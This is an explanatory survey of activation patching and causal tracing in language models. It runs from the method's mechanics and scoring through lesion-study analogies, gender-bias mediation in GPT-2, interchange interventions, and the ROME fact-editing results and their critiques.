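# Activation patching and causal intervention methods for localizing computation in language models

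## How an activation is swapped between two runs of a language model

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry out a given computation. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and replaces some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied activations carried something the output depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers use it mostly on transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. In the experiments that made it well known, researchers studied how GPT-2, a family of openly available models from OpenAI, recalls facts and picks the right name to finish a sentence.

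### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) count four tokens for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, a running total that starts as the embedding. Each layer of the network adds to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream.

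Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, mixes the vectors it finds there according to those weights, passes the mixture through a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream where it is working. It cannot draw on later positions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) work on one position at a time. Such a layer multiplies the residual stream by one learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step before each component, one layer does this at each position:

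stream after attention = stream before + sum of the outputs of all heads

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP

An activation is a vector that one of these components computes on a given input. Activation patching changes only activations, which vary with the prompt, and leaves the network's weights the same in every run.

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing, and what counts is the distance between logits. For two candidate answers,

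P(Paris) / P(Rome) = *e* to the power of (logit of Paris − logit of Rome).

The quantity in the brackets is the logit difference. It suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so each component adds to the logits separately, apart from the rescaling by the final normalization layer.

### Why reading an activation is not enough

One way to study an activation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activation. If the probe is accurate, the activation contains information about that property, but the model may not use it. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote to it, including information that no later component uses.

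In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor, and none stated a credential. Probes recovered the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between the two activations to one of the runs. Doing this at layer 8 moved the confidence of a probe at the last layer by about 1% of the full distance, while doing it at layer 36 moved it by 86%. Measuring the effect with a probe weakens the result somewhat, but the model's own predictions showed the same pattern. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while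 patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

A probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct shows a similar mismatch. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the model's activations into thousands of simpler directions, or features, and removed some of them while the model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer reversed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the difference is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in vision models that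 count objects. Patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

An intervention avoids the problem because the researcher sets the activation and leaves the input alone. A network computes the same thing every time it receives the same prompt, so any change in the output must come from the changed activation. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour while leaving open several accounts of what the component does.

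### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The researcher records the logits.
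3. In the patched run it receives "The Colosseum is in" again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, the researcher overwrites that component's activation with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the altered value.

If the patched run's output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later components used it. The two subjects need the same number of tokens so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

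Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool in which a user performs such a patch by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. They used it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the same two landmarks, in prompts lengthened to end in "the city of". In that model, "um", the last token of "Colosseum", is at the same position as "Tower". Copying the residual stream after layer 20 from "Tower" to "um" was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". They stress that a single patch does not show that the information is only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of prompts.

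The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. An activation at "Colosseum" reflects the language of the sentence, the fact that it concerns a landmark, and which landmark it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how different second prompts isolate different parts of the computation. Swapping in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language. Using "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark, and using a pair of prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" shows where it selects which fact to recall. The experiment can't detect processing that is the same for both prompts. For example, a component that promotes place names in general does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its activation changes nothing.

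### Noising, denoising and ablation

In denoising, the procedure described above, the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. Roughly, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary, and the two often give different results for the same component.

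Ablation is an older and cruder method than patching. It replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs, rather than with an activation from a contrasting prompt. This disrupts everything the component was doing. Zeroing an MLP output at "Colosseum" may spoil the answer because that layer retrieves the city or because it represents that the sentence is in English, and a researcher can't tell which from the model's output alone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation for this reason. They add that an activation from a real prompt tends to keep the network closer to its usual states.

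### The normalized score

A raw change in the logit difference is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the two runs were to begin with. Zhang and Nanda therefore divide it by that distance:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour in full.

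Take an invented example. In the clean run the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 4, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable. In the corrupted run the difference is −3, and "Rome" is about 20 times as probable as "Paris". One patch brings the difference to 0.5. The score is

(0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5.

The patch has moved the score halfway from one run's value to the other's. "Paris" is now only about 1.6 times as likely as "Rome". Someone who looked only at the model's top answer would see a complete switch from "Rome" to "Paris", just as they would at a score of 0.9.

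Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, points out. If the patch in the example had brought the difference to 5, the score would have been 8/7, an overshoot. A difference of −4 would have given a score of −1/7, meaning that the clean activation had pushed the answer further towards "Rome". The formula becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

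### Sweeps and heat maps

Researchers seldom know in advance where to patch, so they repeat the patched run for every layer and token position, average the scores over many prompt pairs, and plot them as a heat map, typically with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. Each cell needs its own full run, a drawback that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, singles out. In a model with 80 layers, a single pair of eight-token prompts takes 640 patched runs. Attribution patching needs far fewer runs because it estimates the effects from gradients. In one version that Ferrando and colleagues describe, two forward passes and one backward pass score every connection in the network. However, later work found settings in which such estimates miss components that actual patching would identify.

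Parts of a residual-stream map follow from the architecture alone. At the opening "The", the score is exactly 0 in every layer, because the prompts have not yet diverged and no position can draw on later ones. At the last position after the last layer, the score is exactly 1, because the copied vector determines all the logits. Elsewhere, high scores usually appear at the subject tokens in early layers and at the final position in late layers. In the layers where scores fall at the subject and rise at the final position, attention heads move the information from one to the other. Patching the subject after those layers has little effect because the information has already moved.

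The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so a bright cell in such a map doesn't show which layer computed the information. To find the source, researchers patch the output of one MLP layer, which holds only what that layer added, or the output of one attention head. Maps for heads usually have layers on one axis and heads on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer units. Even with a finer patch, every later component recomputes its output from the altered state, and the score reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

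### Overlapping names

The literature has several names for this operation, with slightly different meanings. "Causal tracing" originally meant denoising with a corrupted run made by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Some authors have since used it for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term because this causes confusion.

The term "interchange intervention" comes from work that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as running the model on a "base" input while fixing some of its variables to the values they would take under one or more "source" inputs. With a single source, this is activation patching, and *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, treats the two terms as synonyms. The source is the clean prompt in denoising and the corrupted prompt in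 noising, and the base is the other prompt.

Resample ablation is another name for noising. The method replaces an activation with one sampled from a run on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the term "resample intervention" because it removes nothing from the network.

Causal mediation analysis is the broadest of these terms and comes from the general study of cause and effect. It measures how much of a cause's influence on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write the indirect effect as the outcome when the mediator takes its natural value minus the outcome when the researcher sets it to another value. Zhang and Nanda subtract in the opposite order, patched run minus unpatched run, so the same result can be positive in one paper and negative in another.

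### Five choices in every experiment

Whatever they call the method, researchers have to make the same choices before running an experiment. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to prompts with conflicting meanings, lists most of the choices that the result depends on.

1. The corrupted input. The researcher can swap "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum", change a different word, or add noise to the embeddings.
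2. The replacement value. It can come from a single run on another prompt, from an average over many runs, or be plain zero.
3. The direction, noising or denoising.
4. The unit patched. This can be the residual stream at one position, the output of an MLP layer or attention head, or something much smaller. An example in *pyvene* replaces three dimensions of one MLP output at one token, with "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source.
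5. The metric. Besides the logit difference, researchers use the probability of the correct answer, its rank among all tokens, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution between two runs.

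## From brain lesions to causal mediation in GPT-2

### What a deficit after brain damage shows

Neurologists located functions by studying damage long before computer scientists did. If a patient loses an ability after an injury to one part of the brain, that part probably contributed to the ability. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* explains that lesions link a region to behaviour causally, while recordings of brain activity show only a correlation.

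A single deficit is weak evidence about what a brain region does. Suppose damage to region A impairs speaking but leaves comprehension intact. Region A may be specific to speaking, or both abilities may depend on it and speaking may need more of it, so moderate damage affects speaking first. A second patient with damage to region B and the reverse pattern makes the second explanation much less likely, because speaking would have to be more fragile than comprehension in one patient but not in the other. Neuropsychologists call this pair of findings a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. Researchers usually conclude that the two areas are relatively independent. The classical argument for this conclusion assumes that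 the brain consists of separate modules, which critics have disputed at length.

Damage can also mislead about where a function is located, because an injury to one region often reduces activity in healthy regions connected to it. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, the neurologist von Monakow called this "diaschisis" from 1902 and held that after less severe lesions the lost function returns as the remote effect wears off. A deficit in the first week may therefore come from a region that the injury never touched, and may be gone when the patient is tested months later. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* reports that estimates of its prevalence vary widely, partly with the time since the stroke. Other regions can also take over the damaged region's function.

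Redundancy leads to the opposite error. If either of two structures can support an ability, damaging one causes no deficit, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the damaged structure plays no part in the ability. In the simulations of *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, some deficits appeared only after particular combinations of lesions.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation reproduces all 3,510 switching transistors that earlier researchers had mapped from photographs of the chip. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as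 the chip's behaviours. They held each transistor in turn permanently on by forcing its input high, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of the game.

Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For 200 transistors the lesion stopped two games, for 186 it stopped exactly one, and for 1,565 it made no difference. (These counts add up to one more than the chip has.) By the logic of a lesion study, some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading. Transistors form small circuits such as adders, and a game fails when it happens to need the damaged circuit while starting up. You can't tell from the lesion results that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a register or writes to memory.

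The lesions failed even without the complications of biology. The chip is deterministic, it does not heal, and the researchers could disable one transistor without touching its neighbours. Part of the problem was the behaviour they measured. Starting a game involves many kinds of operation, and a blank screen doesn't show which one failed. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled the exact code, for instance by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step.

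### Removing units from artificial networks

Researchers can damage artificial neural networks just as precisely. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in three image classifiers by fixing their activations at zero. A "single direction" is the activation of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. As they removed more units, accuracy on the training images fell faster in networks that had to memorize partly shuffled labels than in networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

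They also tested whether the units that respond most selectively matter most. For each unit they computed

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two),

which is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Selectivity barely predicted the damage from removing a unit. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, where the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. A unit's activity is thus a poor guide to its importance, much as a probe's accuracy is. However, the answer depended on the outcome. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units had little effect on overall accuracy but could matter a good deal for specific classes. The replacement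 value made a difference too: in the photograph networks of Morcos and colleagues, clamping units to their average did more harm than clamping them to zero.

Most attention heads in transformers turned out to be individually dispensable. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only eight changed translation quality significantly when removed alone, and for half of those the quality went up. The team then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. They ranked heads by multiplying each head's output by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that output, which estimates the effect of zeroing the head without doing it. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in a version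 of Google's BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply beyond that.

So a head that can be removed without harm is redundant only while the rest of the model is intact. Removing many such heads at once can still impair the model, as with redundant structures in the brain. Later components may also partly compensate for an ablation, which further hides the head's usual contribution.

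### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, replaced a component's activation with its value from another input instead of lesioning the component. They used causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had illustrated in 2001 with a medical example. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is a mediator, and the drug's total effect combines its direct effect with its indirect effect through aspirin. In GPT-2, editing the prompt corresponds to changing the treatment, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

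One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the ratio of two probabilities:

*y* = P(he) / P(she).

A ratio below 1 agrees with the stereotype of nurses as women. In their worked example the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change,

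total effect = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To split this effect, the researchers ran each prompt with the mediator set to the value it takes on the other prompt:

direct effect = *y*(man, mediator as for "nurse") / *y*(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, mediator as for "man") / *y*(nurse) − 1.

They averaged each quantity over many prompts. An activation patch with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source gives the indirect effect. The reverse patch, from "nurse" into "man", gives the direct effect, which is how much changing the word affects the output without acting through the mediator.

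The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. Each edit replaced the profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "doctor" became "woman". The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias comes from training. In GPT-2 small, the average effect was much larger for stereotypically female professions (129) than for stereotypically male ones (15).

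The attention experiments used a different kind of prompt, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", where "she" is the nurse, and the alternative is "was screaming", where "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and patched only the attention weights, which determine how strongly each head at the pronoun draws on each earlier word.

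On Winobias, a collection of such sentences, patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all of them. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three with the largest individual effects, one attended to the stereotypical candidate ("nurse" when the pronoun is "she"), one to the words just after it, and one to the other candidate. Many of the 134 heads outside the top ten reduced the effect, so some of the contributions cancel out. The team had dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. Without this filter, the total effect in GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12, so these results apply to sentences where the model's bias is fairly strong.

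Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that represents a word after a given layer, rather than a number in the middle of an MLP layer. They patched these neurons at the profession word, and patching about 4% of them was enough to match the effect of patching them all. Of that 4%, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This early concentration is not surprising, since the edit replaces the same word they patched.

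Their claim that neurons work "synergistically" needs more caution. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, while patching all neurons together gave 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which uses a ratio of two probabilities. This ratio is *e* to the power of the logit difference, so contributions that add up in the logits multiply in the ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.045, whatever the others did, patching each one alone would give an effect of *e*^0.045 − 1 ≈ 0.046, and these effects would sum to 4.6. Patching all 100 together would give *e*^4.5 − 1 ≈ 89. A gap of this size can therefore appear without any interaction in the logits.

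The sum of the heads' separate effects stayed within about 11% of their joint effect, and Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently. The total effects on Winobias were around 1 or smaller, and at that size the ratio distorts sums much less. The heads' direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network, because a component's effect can depend on the state of the other components. In all but the smallest GPT-2 model, more of the effect passed through the attention weights than around them.

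The results only partly carried over to other models. Two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads. In BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words, the pattern depended on how the researchers scored multi-word continuations.

### Predicting the output of a swap

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters, but many different computations could produce the same number. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention to test whether a network follows a specific algorithm. They wrote down the algorithm, worked out what it would output if they swapped one of its variables, and checked whether the network gave the same output when they swapped activations.

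Their task uses pairs of sentences that differ by a single word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are a kind of plant. With "not" in both sentences, the second entails the first. A two-step algorithm solves every such case by storing the relation between the two words in a variable, *lexrel*, and then reversing it if the sentences contain "not". After ordinary training on sentence pairs, BERT scored 94% on examples without "not" but 2% on those with it, which means it mostly ignored the word. Further training on negated examples raised the second score to 90%.

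The researchers considered 36 locations where this retrained model might store *lexrel*, three tokens in each of twelve layers. Probes could recover the variable at 34 of them, so probing barely narrowed the search. They then tried random interchanges and chose the most promising location, the replaced word of the second sentence in layer 3. There they ran about 7 million interchanges, one for every ordered pair among the 2,678 examples. If the vector at that location stores *lexrel*, replacing it with the vector from another example should flip the model's answer when the two examples have opposite relations and leave it unchanged when they have the same relation.

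The prediction held for every pair within certain groups of examples, the largest of which had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below one in a hundred million, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But 98 examples are less than 4% of the dataset, and a search algorithm picked them after the fact, which supports the word "partially" in the title. BERT may use other locations for other words, and the search was not exhaustive, so larger groups may exist.

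Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the test into a general method: state a causal model, search for activations that might correspond to its variables, and verify the match with interchange interventions. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y* at some location L and then adds *z*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If L holds *x* + *y*, copying its activation from source to base should give

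(4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

If L held only *x*, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the whole sum, the result would be 15. All three outcomes would show that L matters, but only 12 fits the hypothesis. The match is fully established only if the equality holds for every pair of inputs, both at L and at the location that holds *z*.

They applied the method to a harder dataset of sentence pairs with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT reached 88% accuracy, and its activations partly matched the variables of a logical model that solves the task. An older recurrent network reached 46%, and its activations showed no such match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) then used the same comparison to train BERT on the relations between phrases that it had represented only in part.

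### From a lesion to a chosen counterfactual

Zeroing a neuron at "nurse" removes all the information it carries, as a lesion would, while setting it to the value it takes when the word is "man" changes only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the value therefore lets researchers test the effect of one chosen difference between inputs, which gives them some of the control that Jonas and Kording lacked with their video games.

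Vig and colleagues point out that patching also has an advantage over clinical trials. A patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the other at the same moment. A language model can process the same sentence under both conditions, which lets researchers measure the effect for each sentence rather than estimate it from group averages. Redundancy remains a problem, because patching one of two heads that carry the same information may change little.

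The counterfactual also has to isolate the property being studied. Changing "she" to "he" alters little besides gender, but changing "nurse" to "man" also removes the profession. A neuron that separates occupations from other nouns could then show an indirect effect on the pronoun without representing gender.

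## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: causal tracing with noised subject words

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores facts, working mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Vig and colleagues could build a counterfactual for a prompt about a nurse by changing one word, but a fact about the Space Needle has no such obvious opposite. Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the name with random noise and looked for the activations that would restore the right answer, a method they called causal tracing.

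### Noising the subject and restoring one state

The team represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the subject and the relation, and the model must complete it with the object, "Seattle". The team collected 1,000 such prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. In the clean run, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0%.

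The corrupted run added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and left the other words unchanged. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and each prompt was run with ten different draws. The average probability of the correct answer fell to 8.47%. It stayed above zero presumably because "is in downtown" still indicates that the answer is a city. With noise of only one standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little for the method to work.

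Adding noise works for subject names of any length and doesn't require a matching second prompt. But the noised vectors don't correspond to any word. Zhang and Nanda later retested the results by replacing the subject with another one instead of adding noise, and by patching single layers.

In the patched run, a case of denoising, the researcher restores the clean residual stream at one token after one layer. Meng and colleagues measured probabilities rather than logit differences:

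total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, with one state restored) − P(corrupted).

The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of it. (An appendix puts the restored probability there at 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points.)

High scores at the last prompt token in the final layers were expected. The new finding was an "early site" of high scores at the last subject token in the middle layers. In "Space Needle", that token is the fragment "le", and the hidden state there already contains much of the information the model needs to answer "Seattle".

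For some names, the last token was not the decisive one. In "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and "Electric" contributed little to recalling where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. The decisive token may therefore depend on which part of the name identifies the subject.

### Separating MLP layers from attention

Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately to find out which components produced the early site. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it.

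At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The MLP peak is labeled layer 17 but comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, more than a fifth of the model. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring a window around layer 32 recovered about 8 points. Because ten layers are restored at once, these results can't show whether the layers make small contributions that add up or depend on one another.

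A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers do the recalling or merely contain the result:

1. Run the noised prompt and save the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token.
2. Run it again and restore the clean state at that token after a chosen layer.
3. Hold all later MLP outputs at that token at their saved, corrupted values, and let everything else compute as usual.

With the MLP layers severed in this way, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Severing attention did not produce this difference between layers. The natural interpretation is that a low-layer state identifies the subject, the middle MLP layers add what the model has learned about it, and a higher-layer state already includes that information. Part of the lost effect in the lowest layers could also come from interference,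 since the frozen MLP outputs still reflect the noised name.

Causal tracing produced similar maps for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), although attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more important in both than in GPT-2 XL.

### From activations to weights: the ROME edit

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers receive a vector representing the subject at its last token and output properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Later researchers tested this route by blocking attention between positions. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that swapping a transformer's layers changes its behaviour little.

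Tracing alone could not establish this, because it changes activations and the hypothesis concerns weights. The team therefore designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact in one MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's second matrix, *W*, as a memory in which the neuron activations form a key *k* and the layer's output is the value *Wk*. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME proceeds as follows.

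1. It averages the neuron activations at the last subject token over texts that end in "Space Needle" after different random openings. This gives the key *k*\*.
2. It searches for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*:

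*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*.

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the fraction and leaves *v*\*. For any key *k* with *u*ᵀ*k* = 0, the added term is zero and the output doesn't change, so the edit can leave other facts intact.

To test ROME, the team compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. On 7,500 of these in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for practically every original prompt and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts but reached only 87.9% on paraphrases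 and 40.4% on similar subjects.

The team then varied the layer and token used for the edits. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate picture of where and how the model stores facts.

However, step 2 searches for any vector that produces the target answer. Its success shows that an MLP layer can control the answer from that position, but the original fact may still be stored somewhere else.

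### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The agreement at layer 18 was also based on averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on individual facts. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, a fact that traces to layer 6 should be easier to overwrite at that layer than one that traces to layer 18.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. For the tracing effect at a layer, they restored five adjacent MLP layers, took the largest effect at any token and divided it by the total effect. They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

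rewrite score = (P after edit − P before edit) / (1 − P before edit).

Causal tracing located many facts in layers far from the ones that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, some in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. ROME still overwrote these facts. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

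The researchers then fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains.

| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

These figures slightly overstate the finding. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues obtained the same result in settings where edit success varied more: paraphrases, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and localization by zeroing activations.

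They also tried four other kinds of edit, which made the model repeat its answer to the noised prompt, erased the correct answer, strengthened it, or made the model give it despite the noise. Across all the editing problems and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most closely related to success when they fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise, which is the edit most like tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

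So a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, and tracing a particular fact doesn't help much in choosing which layer to edit.

Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model's activations carry information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding which weights to change to alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues admit that this is puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily reordering the layers greatly damages a transformer.

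On this reading, there is still evidence that MLP layers at the last subject token help recall facts. ROME also works better on average at that token than at others, although Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. But if a trace shows only what activations carry, it can't by itself locate the weights that store the fact, which is what Meng and colleagues had set out to find.

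### Facts with more than one route

An edit could succeed at many layers because recall is spread over many layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

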